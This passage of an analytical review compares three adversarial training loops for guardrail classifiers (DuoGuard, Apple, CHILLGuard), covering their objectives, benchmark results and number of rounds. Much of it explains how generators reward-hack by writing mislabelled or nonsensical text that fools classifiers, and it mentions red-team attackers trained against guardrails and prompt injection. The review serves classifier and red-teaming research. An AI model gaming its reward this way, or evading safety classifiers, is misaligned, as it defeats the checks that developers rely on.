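J = sum over texts of [clip(π_new/π_old, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × R] − β × KL(π_new‖π_old)

- π_new is the probability that the generator now assigns to a text.
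- π_old is the probability that the previous round's generator assigned to it.
- The clip function leaves the ratio of these two numbers alone between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and replaces anything outside that range with the nearest limit.
- KL(π_new‖π_old) is the divergence of the new generator from the previous round's generator.
- β is the weight on this penalty, which Apple's team set to 0.01.

Training makes texts with a positive R more likely and texts with a negative R less likely. Clipping limits how much the generator can gain from any one text. The paper doesn't give a value for ε, but if it were 0.2, the reward part of the objective would stop rising once a text with a positive R was 1.2 times as likely as before.

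Apple's objective has no judge to check the label, and the three variants from the DuoGuard example show the effect. Their rewards are 0.105 for A, 0.916 for B and 1.609 for C, with an average of 0.877 and a standard deviation of 0.615. R is therefore −1.26 for A, 0.06 for B and 1.19 for C. The generator would learn to avoid A and to write more texts like C, which is harmless but has the wrong label. A developer would want texts like B, but its R is so close to zero that training would barely encourage them.

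If the classifier's loss is nearly the same for every text in a batch, the standard deviation is close to zero, and dividing by it turns tiny differences in loss into large values of R. The generator then responds to noise as strongly as it would to a real difference.

The mix of texts in a batch also affects the update. Apple's generator uses one instruction for safe texts and another for harmful ones, and the paper doesn't state whether a batch can contain both. If it can, and the classifier makes larger errors on harmful texts, a good safe text would get a below-average reward, and the update would make the generator less likely to write it. DuoGuard avoids this problem by comparing only variants of the same seed.

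The paper describes the reward r as the classifier's loss, which depends on two labels, safe and harmful, but its formula sums a loss over every token in the text and every word in the vocabulary. That sum would measure how badly a language model predicts the text, and it would reward unusual wording whether or not the classifier made a mistake. The formula may be a copying error, since the paper repeatedly describes the reward as the classifier's loss, but anyone reproducing the method would have to choose between the two.

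The KL term penalizes distance from the previous round's generator rather than from the base model, so it is back at zero when each round begins. A generator can therefore drift far from the base model over several rounds without ever incurring a large penalty.

After GRPO training, the generator again writes 10,000 examples, and the classifier trains on them. It apparently trains on all of them, because Apple's paper doesn't describe any filtering. DuoGuard's classifier trains only on new texts that it previously got wrong and that passed the judge.

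### How CHILLGuard changes the recipe

Yu and colleagues trained classifiers in three sizes, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and ran the following steps:

1. Train a first classifier on the 405,007 examples in the training set.
2. Have the untrained generator rewrite each example four times.
3. Train a second classifier from scratch on the original examples and the rewrites.
4. Use the second classifier's mistakes on those rewrites to build preference pairs, and update the generator once.
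5. Have the updated generator write a new set of rewrites.
6. Train the final classifier from scratch on the original examples and the new rewrites.

The classifier trains on all the rewrites, including those an earlier classifier already got right. Four rewrites of every example would come to about 1.6 million texts, but Yu and colleagues don't report how many they kept. They also don't describe any check on whether each rewrite still matches its label. CHILLGuard replaces the first set of rewrites, so the final classifier doesn't train on them, whereas DuoGuard keeps its old synthetic examples and adds new ones.

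The generators also learn from different kinds of mistakes. DuoGuard's classifier labels variants it hasn't seen before. CHILLGuard's second classifier has already trained on the rewrites it labels in step 4, so its remaining mistakes are ones that training didn't fix. Some of these texts will be real edge cases. Others will be mislabeled rewrites, which a classifier may keep getting "wrong" because the rest of its training data contradicts their labels. Apple's team discards its highest-loss examples for this reason, but CHILLGuard can make such examples the preferred texts.

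CHILLGuard also scores something different. Its untrained generator rates each rewrite from 1 to 5 for quality instead of harmfulness, and the program counts a score of 3 or more as good. The researchers then sort the rewrites into four levels of their own and build pairs in this order of priority:

| Priority | Preferred text | Rejected text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Misclassified, good quality | Correctly classified, good quality |
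| 2 | Misclassified, good quality | Correctly classified, poor quality |
| 3 | Misclassified, poor quality | Correctly classified, good quality |

They exclude pairs in which both texts are of poor quality, because these would add noise.

CHILLGuard always pairs a preferred text that fooled the classifier with a rejected text that didn't. In the lowest-priority pairs, this trains the generator to favor a bad text that fools the classifier over a good one that doesn't. DuoGuard is stricter because a text must pass the judge before it can be the preferred one. Unlike CHILLGuard, it also occasionally uses pairs with a level 3 variant, which train the generator not to fool the classifier by changing the label.

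Variant C could therefore qualify as a preferred text under CHILLGuard, alongside B. Although C is harmless, the generator might give it a quality score of 4 or 5 if it is fluent and close to the seed's subject, and that score would qualify it. A strict judge might mark it down for losing the seed's harmful intent, but the paper doesn't include the generator's scoring instruction.

### CHILLGuard's variable beta

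Standard DPO uses the same β for every pair. Yu and colleagues argue that this suits neither easy pairs, which the generator already separates well, nor hard ones. Their version, called model-aware direct preference optimization (MDPO), changes β during training according to the reward gap:

gap = β × [log(p(w)/p_ref(w)) − log(p(l)/p_ref(l))]

DPO passes this same quantity to the sigmoid function. A large gap means the generator already favours the preferred text much more than the reference model does.

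The program works through the pairs in batches of 16. In each batch it drops the four gaps furthest from a running average and takes the mean of the other 12, so that a few extreme pairs don't distort the result. It then sets β for the whole batch:

new β = β × σ(mean gap in the batch) / σ(running average gap)

Afterwards it updates the running average, giving 90% of the weight to the old value and 10% to the new batch.

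The starting β is 0.1. If the running average is 0.5, a hard batch with a mean gap of 0.2 gets a β of 0.088, and an easy batch with a mean gap of 1 gets 0.117. As long as the batch mean and the running average are both zero or above, each sigmoid lies between 0.5 and 1, so β stays between 0.05 and 0.2. Even the lower limit is five times the β that DuoGuard uses.

According to Yu and colleagues, the lower β lets the generator concentrate on hard pairs, and the higher one stops it from overtraining on easy pairs. That is a reasonable account of where training would eventually settle, because a lower β allows the generator to move further from the reference model, but it fits the size of individual updates less well. DPO pushes on each pair with strength β × σ(−gap), which shrinks when β does. For a hard pair with a gap of 0.2, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.088 reduces the push from 0.045 to 0.040.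 For an easy pair with a gap of 1, raising β from 0.1 to 0.117 increases it from 0.027 to 0.028. Within a single update, then, the adjustment shifts the emphasis slightly towards easy pairs. The optimizer also rescales the updates, so the overall effect is hard to predict from the formula. The final classifiers did score higher with MDPO than with standard DPO, but the reason may not be the one Yu and colleagues give.

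The paper describes adjusting β for each pair, but its formulas adjust it for each batch. Under the formulas, a hard pair in an easy batch gets the higher β meant for easy pairs.

### The three systems side by side

Neither DuoGuard's paper nor CHILLGuard's specifies the reference model in its DPO loss. This makes little difference for CHILLGuard because its generator has only one update, so the obvious choices, the base model and the previous round's generator, are the same model. It could matter for DuoGuard if its generator had more than one update. The formulas use the same symbol for the reference model in every round, which suggests the base model but doesn't confirm it.

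| | DuoGuard | Apple | CHILLGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Qwen2.5, 0.5B | Lite-Oute-1, 300M | Qwen3, 1.7B, 4B and 8B |
| Generator | Dolphin 2.9.4, 8B | Dolphin 2.1, 7B | Dolphin 3.0, 8B |
| Reward | Classifier's loss in theory; in practice, a mistake by the classifier on a text that passes the harmfulness check | Classifier's loss | A mistake by the classifier, with pairs ranked by quality score |
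| Update rule | DPO | Fine-tuning on hard examples, GRPO, or both | MDPO |
| β | 0.01 | 0.01 (GRPO only) | 0.1, adjusted for each batch |
| KL reference | Not stated | Previous round's generator | Not stated |
| Generator updates | Not stated | Not stated; one set of results is labelled "aligned x2" | One |

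## Does the classifier improve, and for how many rounds?

All three teams built classifiers that beat existing ones on several benchmarks. Each team also assembled a large training set, and better data can improve a classifier without any adversary, so these results alone don't show that the loop works. Only Yu and colleagues compared a trained generator with an untrained one. With their own training method, training the generator raised the classifier's F1 by four to five points. In Apple's experiments, rewarding the generator for fooling the classifier never helped, and a second round of this made the classifier clearly worse.

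### DuoGuard's lead over larger models

Deng and colleagues compared DuoGuard with four existing guardrail models on six public benchmarks. The table shows F1, multiplied by 100, on the English versions for DuoGuard and two of its rivals:

| Benchmark | DuoGuard, 0.5B | Llama Guard 3, 8B | Llama Guard 3, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 82.3 | 88.4 | 43.4 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 70.8 | 79.0 | 36.8 |
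| ToxicChat | 70.1 | 54.0 | 22.3 |
| BeaverTails | 86.1 | 70.1 | 51.6 |
| RTP-LX | 91.7 | 48.5 | 54.6 |
| XSafety | 48.5 | 40.5 | 62.3 |
| Average | 74.9 | 63.4 | 45.2 |

DuoGuard averages 11.5 points higher than a model sixteen times its size. More than 60% of that lead comes from RTP-LX, a test of toxic language. Without it, DuoGuard would average 71.6 and the larger model 66.4. DuoGuard's seed data includes several collections of toxic comments and hate speech, so the classifier may just have learned a definition of harm close to the one that benchmark uses. The seed data also includes the training portions of ToxicChat and BeaverTails. Deng and colleagues removed any overlap with the test sets, but a classifier still has an advantage on new examples from a source it has trained on.

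The larger Llama Guard 3 did better than DuoGuard on OpenAI Moderation and XSTest. The XSTest result is disappointing because the benchmark consists largely of edge cases, which the method is meant to supply. On XSafety, DuoGuard scored 14 points below the smaller Llama Guard 3, which did badly on almost everything else. Deng and colleagues don't explain this result. A shortage of English data can't be the reason, because English dominates the seed data and DuoGuard scored 60.4 on the German version.

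### Adversarial examples, or just more French and German?

Deng and colleagues also tracked the classifier over three iterations. At iteration 0, it had trained only on the seed data. After iteration 1, its F1 rose substantially in French, Spanish and German, with the largest gains in Spanish and German. By iteration 2, its scores in those three languages were similar and closer to its English score. Deng and colleagues describe no comparable gain for English.

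Adding text in the missing languages would be expected to produce this pattern, whether or not the text was adversarial. The seed data is mostly in English, while most of the first round's synthetic data is in other languages. In a separate experiment without a generator, Deng and colleagues trained a classifier on the English seed data alone, and it scored 51.3 on a French translation of OpenAI Moderation. Adding the French seed data raised that to 65.2. It also raised the German score by 12.9 points and the Spanish score by 7.4, even though the new data contained neither language.

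Deng and colleagues don't report comparing a classifier trained on the variants that fooled its predecessor with one trained on the same number of randomly chosen variants, in the same mix of languages. That comparison would show what adversarial selection adds. They also don't report comparing a trained generator with an untrained one.

Comparing the iterations can't show whether updating the generator improves the classifier. According to the published algorithm, the generator has had one DPO update when it writes the texts for iteration 2. But the classifier also has more training data by then, so any improvement could come from the update or from the extra examples.

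Deng and colleagues showed that the finished dataset is useful for other models. They trained Llama 3.2 1B on it, and the resulting classifier averaged 75.7 in English, compared with 45.2 for Llama Guard 3 1B, which Meta built from the same model. The choice of base model therefore doesn't explain DuoGuard's lead over models of similar size. The loop may not explain it either, because the dataset still contains the roughly two million seed examples.

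A larger classifier, with 1.5 billion parameters, averaged 76.2. The researchers present this as evidence that the small classifier's mistakes can help train a stronger one. To support that claim, they would need to compare the larger classifier with one of the same size trained only on the seed data. The improvement over the small classifier is also only 1.3 points, which is smaller than a 2-point inconsistency in the paper's results. One table gives the small classifier's German average as 71.9, and another gives it as 73.9.

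### Apple's results on ToxicChat

Ilin and colleagues concentrated on ToxicChat because they judged that their bulk synthetic data had done little there. They began with a classifier trained on cleaned data from three public datasets, then continued training it on 10,000 examples from each version of the generator:

| Source of the extra 10,000 examples | F1 | AUPR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6856 | 0.7371 |
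| Generator fine-tuned on hard examples | 0.5721 | 0.7829 |
| The same, plus reward training | 0.5662 | 0.7756 |
| The same, plus a second round of reward training | 0.4704 | 0.6942 |

The researchers label the last version "aligned x2" without defining it, but a second round of reward training is the natural reading.

The fine-tuned generator raised the classifier's AUPR by 0.046 and lowered its F1 by 0.114. One round of reward training then lowered both scores slightly. The second round lowered them much further, leaving the classifier worse on both measures than without a generator. After reading the generated texts, Ilin and colleagues blamed the lack of gains on examples that didn't fit their intended labels.

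### How AUPR can rise while F1 falls

AUPR depends only on how the classifier ranks the prompts, while F1 also depends on where the threshold falls. Suppose a test has ten prompts, four of them harmful, and the classifier flags anything that scores above 0.5:

| | Harmful prompts | Safe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Scores before retraining | 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.8, and five below 0.4 |
| Scores after retraining | 0.95, 0.9, 0.85, 0.8 | 0.7, 0.65, 0.6, 0.55, and two below 0.4 |

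Before retraining, the classifier flags three harmful prompts and one safe one, so F1 is 0.75. AUPR is about 0.80, because one safe prompt ranks above three harmful ones. After retraining, every harmful prompt ranks above every safe one, so AUPR is 1. But four safe prompts now score above the 0.5 threshold, so the classifier flags them along with the four harmful ones, and F1 drops to 0.67. Raising the threshold to 0.75 would bring F1 to 1.

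Something similar must have happened in Apple's experiment, at least in part. Rearranging the formula for F1 gives the precision needed to reach a particular F1 at each level of recall:

precision = F1 × recall / (2 × recall − F1)

The classifier scored an F1 of 0.572, but its area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) was 0.783, so some other threshold must give a higher F1. If 0.572 were the highest F1 at any threshold, it would limit the precision possible at each recall, and the AUPR could be at most about 0.72. Repeating this calculation with other F1 values shows that the best F1 must be at least 0.63. That minimum is below the 0.686 the classifier scored before it saw any generated text, and we would need the full curve to know whether the best threshold gives an F1 above 0.686.

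Ilin and colleagues don't report precision and recall separately, so the direction of the shift is uncertain. On HarmBench, F1 rose from 0.839 to 0.874 with the fine-tuned generator, which means recall rose from about 72% to 78%. This suggests that, as with the bulk data, the classifier may simply have become more likely to flag any prompt, including the safe ones in ToxicChat.

A developer could correct for this by choosing a new threshold on separate validation data. That wouldn't fully fix the classifier from the second round of reward training, because it also got worse at ranking texts.

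### Apple's claims and Apple's numbers

The fine-tuned generator did help on the other benchmarks, raising F1 from 0.595 to 0.615 on OpenAI Moderation and from 0.818 to 0.848 on WildGuard. Ilin and colleagues published only ToxicChat results for the generators trained with rewards.

The researchers conclude that their approaches surpassed the HarmAug classifier's results on ToxicChat, HarmBench and WildGuard. On ToxicChat, HarmAug has an F1 of 0.669 and an AUPR of 0.755. The fine-tuned generator produced a classifier that beat the AUPR but fell well short of the F1. The two Apple classifiers that beat HarmAug's F1 didn't use the loop. One trained on cleaned data, and the other trained on bulk synthetic text that the team had filtered for resemblance to ToxicChat.

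The loop wasn't needed to beat HarmAug on the other two benchmarks either. On WildGuard, the classifier passed HarmAug's score of 0.758 before the generator wrote anything. On HarmBench, text from the fine-tuned generator raised the classifier's score from 0.839 to 0.874, above HarmAug's 0.861, but training on a million bulk queries had given 0.881. In another experiment, training on cleaned data with no synthetic text gave 0.988.

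The title of Ilin and colleagues' paper mentions reinforcement learning, but it lowered both scores in the only comparison they published. The evidence for fine-tuning the generator is stronger but incomplete, because the team didn't train the classifier on 10,000 examples from the original Dolphin model. Some of the gains might have occurred even if the generator hadn't been fine-tuned.

### What training the generator added to CHILLGuard

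Yu and colleagues report that their largest classifier scored an F1 of 89.77 on their own test set. That is 12.33 points, or 15.92%, higher than the runner-up, Alibaba's guardrail model Qwen3Guard-8B-Strict, which scored 77.44.

The researchers also trained classifiers with parts of the method missing, and the F1 scores show where the lead comes from:

| Training data | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
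| Original examples only | 63.80 | 79.89 | 78.87 |
| Plus rewrites from the untrained generator | 77.43 | 85.46 | 84.42 |
| Plus rewrites from a generator trained with DPO | 72.57 | 88.45 | 88.85 |
| Plus rewrites from a generator trained with MDPO | 82.72 | 89.43 | 89.77 |

Trained on the original examples alone, the largest classifier was 1.43 points ahead of Qwen3Guard. Adding rewrites from the untrained generator increased the lead by 5.55 points. Training the generator with MDPO added another 5.35, a little under half of the total lead.

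This is the best evidence from any of the three teams that training the generator helps. Each classifier starts from the same pre-trained model. The CHILLGuard team also replaces the first set of rewrites instead of adding to it, so the classifiers should have had about the same amount of data whether or not the generator was trained.

The benefit of MDPO over ordinary DPO is less clear. For the two larger classifiers, DPO provided most of the improvement and MDPO added only about a point. The smallest classifier scored almost five points lower with the DPO-trained generator than with the untrained one. Yu and colleagues don't discuss that drop. A small classifier may be more easily confused by bad rewrites, or the training run may have been unlucky.

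The team also had another language model, Qwen3-30B-Instruct, score the rewrites for faithfulness to the original, difficulty and naturalness. MDPO scored higher than DPO for all three classifier sizes, by 0.49 points for the smallest and by about 0.1 for the others. The researchers didn't have it score the untrained generator's rewrites, so these scores can't show whether training improved the generator.

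### A test set that resembles the training data

Only 1,184 of the 51,745 prompts in CHILLGuard's test set, about 2%, are real users' prompts in their original wording. Most of the others are automated rewrites of real prompts, and the rest came from a Dolphin model. The training set contains more than 118,000 examples made in the same two ways. Yu and colleagues found no duplicates or near-duplicates between the two sets, but a classifier can learn a style of rewriting even when the prompts differ. When the team removed what it calls the "PE-rewritten mechanism", apparently this automated rewriting, the largest classifier's F1 fell from 89.77 to 85.30, a drop nearly as large as the gain from training the generator.

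The labels also favour CHILLGuard. The same panel of language models voted on the labels for both the training and test sets, and its labels matched the consensus of three human annotators on 86.4% of a sample of 1,000 prompts. CHILLGuard, unlike its rivals, could learn the panel's mistakes during training and then be marked correct for repeating them in the test.

Benchmarks from other teams are more informative. Among models with at least 8 billion parameters, CHILLGuard had the highest F1 on all five external sets of prompts. It did less well on chatbots' answers, averaging 79.2 over three datasets, compared with 83.3 for Llama Guard 3.

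Yu and colleagues then fine-tuned several rivals on CHILLGuard's original training data and tested them on two of the external sets:

| Classifier | SafetyPrompts | ChineseSafe |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B-Strict | 58.5 | 59.8 |
| The same, fine-tuned on CHILLGuard's data | 64.6 | 69.1 |
| CHILLGuard, 8B | 73.4 | 77.4 |

The data alone closed about 40% of the gap on SafetyPrompts and just over half on ChineseSafe. Yu and colleagues credit the loop with the rest. That is plausible, but the two models had different training before this experiment, and the untrained generator's rewrites may account for some of the difference. Testing all four versions from the earlier comparison on these benchmarks would have shown more clearly how much the loop contributed.

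### How many rounds have researchers tried?

The published loops are short. The final DuoGuard and CHILLGuard classifiers each trained on text from a generator that had been updated once, although the CHILLGuard team describes its method as three iterations. Apple's longest run seems to have had three updates, one of fine-tuning and two of reward training.

Ilin and colleagues write that the gains from fine-tuning the generator "tend to converge after one iteration", but readers can't check this because they don't publish scores for a second round of fine-tuning. Reward training is the only step they report repeating, and the second round clearly did damage. Their labels are so unreliable that this result is a poor guide to what a well-filtered loop would do.

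Related systems have run for longer, and most of their gains also came early. *FORK* (2026) alternated four updates to an attacker with four updates to a guardrail. Averaged over all versions of the attacker, attacks succeeded 51.0% of the time against the original guardrail, 36.5% after one guardrail update, and 32.7% after two. The rate then stayed between 32.7% and 37.5%. Each new attacker did slightly better than the last against the guardrail it had trained to beat, but two of those three improvements were only 1.6 points, or about one example in a test of 65 pairs. The same pairs were used in training, so the results may not hold for new attacks.

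*EvoDefense* (2026) compared 1, 2, 5 and 10 rounds of a defence that works without access to the chatbot's weights. Against PAIR, an automated method for finding jailbreaks, the second round cut the success rate on one Qwen chatbot from 8.1% to 2.8%. Further rounds brought little improvement and sometimes made the defence worse. For example, another attack, AutoDAN-Turbo, succeeded 4.4% of the time after two rounds and 6.6% after five.

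Neither system retrains a small classifier on a generator's text, so the plateau might come earlier or later in a loop like DuoGuard's. Still, a developer has good reason to test the classifier after every round and keep the best version, which may not be the last.

Longer training can remain stable. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) trained an attacker and a chatbot against each other for 300 steps, normally switching between them every 10 steps. Every version of the method trained stably, and the chatbot remained helpful. However, these steps are much smaller than the rounds in the classifier loops, and the defender was a chatbot rather than a classifier.

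### No repeat runs and no outside attackers

*Learning to Attack and Defend* includes an ablation study, which removed one component of the training method at a time and repeated the comparison with three random seeds, the numbers that set the chance elements of training. The complete method was the safest on average and the most consistent across runs. The scores from DuoGuard, Apple and CHILLGuard appear to come from single runs. In their paper's checklist, Deng and colleagues marked the question about error bars "Not Applicable". A ten-point lead probably isn't due to chance, but MDPO's one-point advantage over DPO could be.

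None of the three teams tested its finished classifier against a new adversary. An attacker would look for the particular classifier's weaknesses, but the benchmarks are fixed lists of texts chosen without regard to them. Redwood Research came closer to a realistic test by timing how long contractors took to find a new failure. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't address every risk from adversarial attacks, and Yu and colleagues write that CHILLGuard needs more work against attackers who adapt.

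A classifier that trains against one generator may learn to catch only the kinds of text that generator writes. *AEGIS* (2025) found a version of this problem in a defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a chatbot reads. When the attacks stayed the same throughout training, the defence overfitted to them and caught fewer new ones. Letting the attacker adapt helped, but an adapting generator can still produce some kinds of text more often than others.

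A better test would be to train a second generator, from a different base model, against the finished classifier and count how often it succeeds. The teams could also have used the models they already had to measure how often the trained generator fooled the classifier before and after retraining, counting only texts with the right label. None of them reports those figures, so it's unclear whether the classifiers became harder to fool even for the generators they trained against.

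## How can a generator win by writing mislabelled examples?

A classifier's output can disagree with the intended label of a generated text either because the classifier is wrong or because the generator wrote something that doesn't fit the label. Suppose the generator is told to write a safe prompt but writes a request for help with a burglary. A good classifier flags the request, and the program counts this as a mistake. If the reward depends only on classifier error, the generator is rewarded as if the classifier had been wrong, so it can raise its reward by ignoring the instruction. This is a form of reward hacking, which means raising a reward in a way that defeats its purpose.

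As in the earlier example with three variants, mislabelled text can get a higher reward than a real edge case, and improving the classifier widens the gap. Under DuoGuard's reward formula, the burglary request labelled "safe" gets a reward of 3.0 when the classifier gives it a 95% chance of being harmful, and 4.6 when that chance rises to 99%. An edge case that the classifier rates at 50% gets only 0.69, and there are fewer of these as the classifier improves.

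The mathematics behind DuoGuard has the same gap. Deng and colleagues define the generator as a model whose texts keep the labels of their seeds, and then derive the best possible classifier for a given generator. In words, their result is:

p(harmful | text) = how often the generator writes the text as a harmful example / how often it writes the text at all

This is a sensible measure of harm if the generator writes text that matches its labels. But the formula doesn't depend on what the text means, so if the generator writes the same burglary request equally often under both labels, the "best" classifier gives that request a 50% chance of being harmful.

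### What Apple's team saw in the generated text

When Ilin and colleagues read some of their generator's output, they found unsafe text where the instruction called for safe text, and the reverse. They don't report how many texts they read or what share had the wrong label.

The team published five samples from after the reward training, all written in response to the safe instruction. The first is a question about the history of mass shootings in the United States, and the second is a request for an analysis of internet-connected devices, including their security weaknesses. Both look more like useful edge cases than wrong labels. The third is a request for a research paper on green energy, and the fourth is a request to be shown how to do something unspecified. Only the fifth, a question about how to manipulate people, is arguably unsafe. Five samples are too few to refute the team's explanation,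 but these give it little support, and none are from the unsafe instruction.

Reward hacking can't explain all of the poor results either. Most of the drop in F1 on ToxicChat came with text from the fine-tuned generator, before any reward training. That generator may have already learned to write mislabelled text, because some of the hard examples it trained on probably had wrong labels. The team could have tested its explanation by removing the mislabelled texts from the 10,000 examples and retraining the classifier. It had filters that might have removed them, but it doesn't report using those filters on the loop's output.

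A team at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia found a similar flaw when training language models to attack the bank's guardrails (Liu, Kemik and colleagues, 2026, *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*). In one task, the attacker has to hide a particular piece of personal information, such as a phone number, from a detector. If the attacker leaves the number out, the detector correctly finds nothing, but a naive reward counts this as a successful attack. The bank's program therefore searches for the exact value and gives no credit if it is missing. Harmfulness is much harder to check because there is no fixed string to search for.

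In other tasks, a language model judged whether the attack had made a chatbot break a particular policy, and it sometimes counted failed attacks as successes. Liu and colleagues point out that a grading error doesn't prove the attacker learned to exploit it. The same caution applies to Apple's generator, because an uncensored model might sometimes write unsafe text after a safe instruction without any reward training. Ilin and colleagues didn't publish the share of wrong labels before and after that training, so nobody can tell how much of the problem the reward caused.

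### What wrong labels do to the classifier

Mislabelled texts have an outsized effect on retraining. With cross-entropy loss, the correction from each example is proportional to 1 minus the probability the classifier gave the intended label. This difference is 0.95 for the burglary request labelled "safe", 0.5 for the edge case and 0.05 for an easy text with the right label. If 20% of a batch is mislabelled, 30% is edge cases and 50% is easy, the mislabelled texts account for just over half of the total correction.

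Keeping only the texts where the classifier disagrees with the label raises the share of wrong labels further. Suppose the generator writes 2,000 texts, 40 of them mislabelled, and the classifier judges 95% of each group correctly. It gets 98 of the 1,960 correctly labelled texts wrong. It also disagrees with the label on 38 of the mislabelled texts, because it judges them correctly. Wrong labels make up 2% of the original texts but 28% of the 136 disagreements. A developer who adds those 136 texts to the training data would be training the classifier on 38 wrong labels.

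Mislabelled examples could explain the damage from Apple's second round of reward training, but so could repetitive or incoherent text. The published results aren't enough to distinguish between these causes.

Developers often look for wrong labels among the examples with the highest loss. Apple's team did this for its public training data. It trained a classifier with an extra loss term that separated the examples' losses into three clusters, then removed the examples in the cluster with the highest average loss. F1 rose on all four test sets, including from 0.829 to 0.867 on WildGuard.

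Filtering out high-loss texts is less suitable for an adversarial loop, where the generator has learned to write texts that produce high losses. The filter would discard successful edge cases along with mislabelled examples.

Mislabelled examples can be hard to detect even after the classifier has trained on them, because it can memorise the wrong labels. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) explains that a memorised wrong label has a low loss and matches the model's prediction, so neither the loss nor the prediction reveals the error. On a standard set of small photographs, methods that relied on predictions or similar signals estimated the share of wrong labels at no more than 6% of its true value. The paper's method, which examines how each example would change the model's weights, estimated it at 54–96% of the true value. These results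 are preliminary and come from images, and the method may work less well on text.

### Text that has no meaningful label

A generator can also earn a reward by writing nonsense. If the intended label is "harmful" and the generator writes a string of unrelated words, the classifier may reasonably call it safe, since the string asks for nothing. The program still counts this as a classifier mistake. Retraining on many such texts would teach the classifier to flag meaningless text, which wouldn't help it classify real requests.

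A former member of Redwood's adversarial training team recalled a similar problem in a forum comment. The team wanted realistic attack texts, but with a small generator such as GPT-Neo and a badly chosen threshold, it often got strings of seemingly random words that the generator rated as fairly likely and the classifier rated as free of injury. This is one person's recollection, without published figures, but it suggests a weakness in the KL penalty. The penalty depends on how likely a text is under the original model, so it offers little protection against nonsense that the original model rates as likely.

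An undertrained classifier is easier for the generator to exploit. Ilin and colleagues found that the classifier needed at least three epochs, or passes through its training data, before facing the generator. Otherwise the generator could exploit simple weaknesses with trivial examples, and the classifier then overfitted to them. The team doesn't publish results for different numbers of epochs or describe the trivial examples, but if a classifier had barely learned to handle questions, the generator might write thousands of short questions and nothing else. Longer training should remove the simplest weaknesses, but it also makes the classifier more confident about obvious texts, which increases the generator's reward for mislabelling them.

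Simple statistics can catch some nonsense. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report on a guardrail classifier from Astroware AI, describes a filter for translated training examples of at least eight words. It removes a translation if fewer than 40% of the words are distinct or if any pair of consecutive words appears at least four times. This catches repetitive text from a model stuck in a loop, but a string of random words with no repeats would pass.

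The approach in *Fence* might catch that string. It uses a second language model to distinguish real text from synthetic text, and that model's explanations help improve the generator's instructions. But the second model doesn't check whether the text violates the guardrail's rules, so a fluent, realistic request with the wrong label would pass.

### Can a second model check the labels?

DuoGuard's frozen judge addresses the problem directly. Continuing the example above, the table shows how many of the apparent mistakes two imaginary judges would keep:

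| | Correct label | Wrong label | Share with wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| No judge | 98 | 38 | 28% |
| Judge that is right 90% of the time on both groups | 88 | 4 | 4% |
| Judge that also misreads half of the texts that fooled the classifier | 49 | 4 | 8% |

The first judge is very useful. The second keeps out just as many wrong labels but discards half of the real edge cases, which are the reason for running the loop. A text that confuses one language model is likely to confuse another, so a real judge may behave more like the second.

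Wrong labels can also go undetected when the judge and the classifier share a blind spot. Suppose the generator writes a subtly harmful request when the intended label is "safe", and both the judge and the classifier miss the harm. DuoGuard would not add the text to the classifier's training data, because the classifier's label matches the intended one. A loop that trains on every approved text would include it and reinforce the blind spot.

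The judge may become less reliable as the generator trains. DuoGuard marks a text as preferred only when the judge agrees with its label and the classifier doesn't. Usually the classifier is wrong, but sometimes the judge is. The text is preferred in both cases, so the generator could learn to write mislabelled texts that the judge accepts. The judge is frozen, so its weaknesses stay the same throughout training.

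Deng and colleagues don't report how the loop performs without the judge, or how often people agree with the judge's scores. Some of the judge's mistakes may also match mistakes in the seed data. The researchers kept 82,254 comments as safe seeds because Llama 3.1 8B agreed that they were safe, and the judge is fine-tuned from a Llama 3.1 model of the same size. Some seed labels from BeaverTails are also doubtful, because people labelled each question together with an answer. Deng and colleagues treated a question as harmful if any of its labels was "unsafe", so a harmless question with a harmful answer could become a harmful seed, and the judge checks only the variants, not the seeds.

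*HaloGuard 1.0* describes a language-model judge that checked whether translated harmful prompts kept their original intent. In a trial with Amharic, the judge rejected 29 of 30 translations that a separate refusal check and manual review had found accurate. The developers then switched off the intent check for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba. The sample is small, but a filter that rejects nearly everything in a language would leave the classifier with almost no harmful examples in that language.

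A language model is still a better judge than a crude rule. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) compared two rewards for training a guardrail model to write explanations that agree with its labels. A keyword-matching reward approached its maximum within six training steps, which the researchers interpreted as reward hacking. A language-model judge gave lower scores that tracked real improvements more closely. The experiment trained the guardrail rather than an adversary, so it is only indirect evidence about adversarial training loops.

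### Voting and similarity

A majority vote among several judges can correct individual mistakes if the judges make different ones. Three independent judges that are each right 90% of the time reach the right majority verdict 97% of the time. If all three fail on the same 10% of texts, voting doesn't improve accuracy. Models trained on similar public data probably share some of their mistakes, so voting helps, but less than it would with independent judges.

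Apple's team used majority voting to clean its data, with stricter rules for harmful labels than for safe ones. A text labelled "safe" is removed only if the judges call it unsafe with high confidence, while a text labelled "unsafe" is removed whenever the judges don't recognise the harm, even if they are unsure. This removes many safe texts mislabelled as unsafe, but it also removes subtle harmful requests, which are the most important examples for training the classifier. The team published no separate results for voting, so its benefit is unknown.

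Apple's similarity filter has better evidence, having raised F1 on ToxicChat from 0.55 to 0.77. But the team applied it to bulk synthetic queries, not to text from the adversarial loop, so the result doesn't show that the filter stops reward hacking.

The paper leaves unclear whether its filter would catch mislabelled examples. The filter measures cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated, and keeps queries that score at least 0.60. According to the written description, it compares each synthetic query with the average of real examples that have the same label. A harmful request labelled "safe" would usually be far from real safe prompts, so the filter would remove it. But the published formula compares each query with every real example, whatever its label, so the harmful request could pass because it closely resembles a real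 harmful one.

The embeddings came from the HarmAug classifier, so they probably separate harmful text from safe text well only where HarmAug classifies accurately. An edge case that HarmAug misclassifies could be embedded near examples with the opposite label, and the same-label filter would then discard it.

Similarity works best when the target is narrow. *HaloGuard 1.0* used it to find refusals among translated prompts by comparing each text with 16 typical refusal phrases. Refusals in various languages scored between 0.85 and 0.95, while real content scored between 0.40 and 0.61, so a threshold of 0.72 separated them. Harmful and safe edge cases are much closer together because they often share a subject and most of their words.

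### How many labels are wrong?

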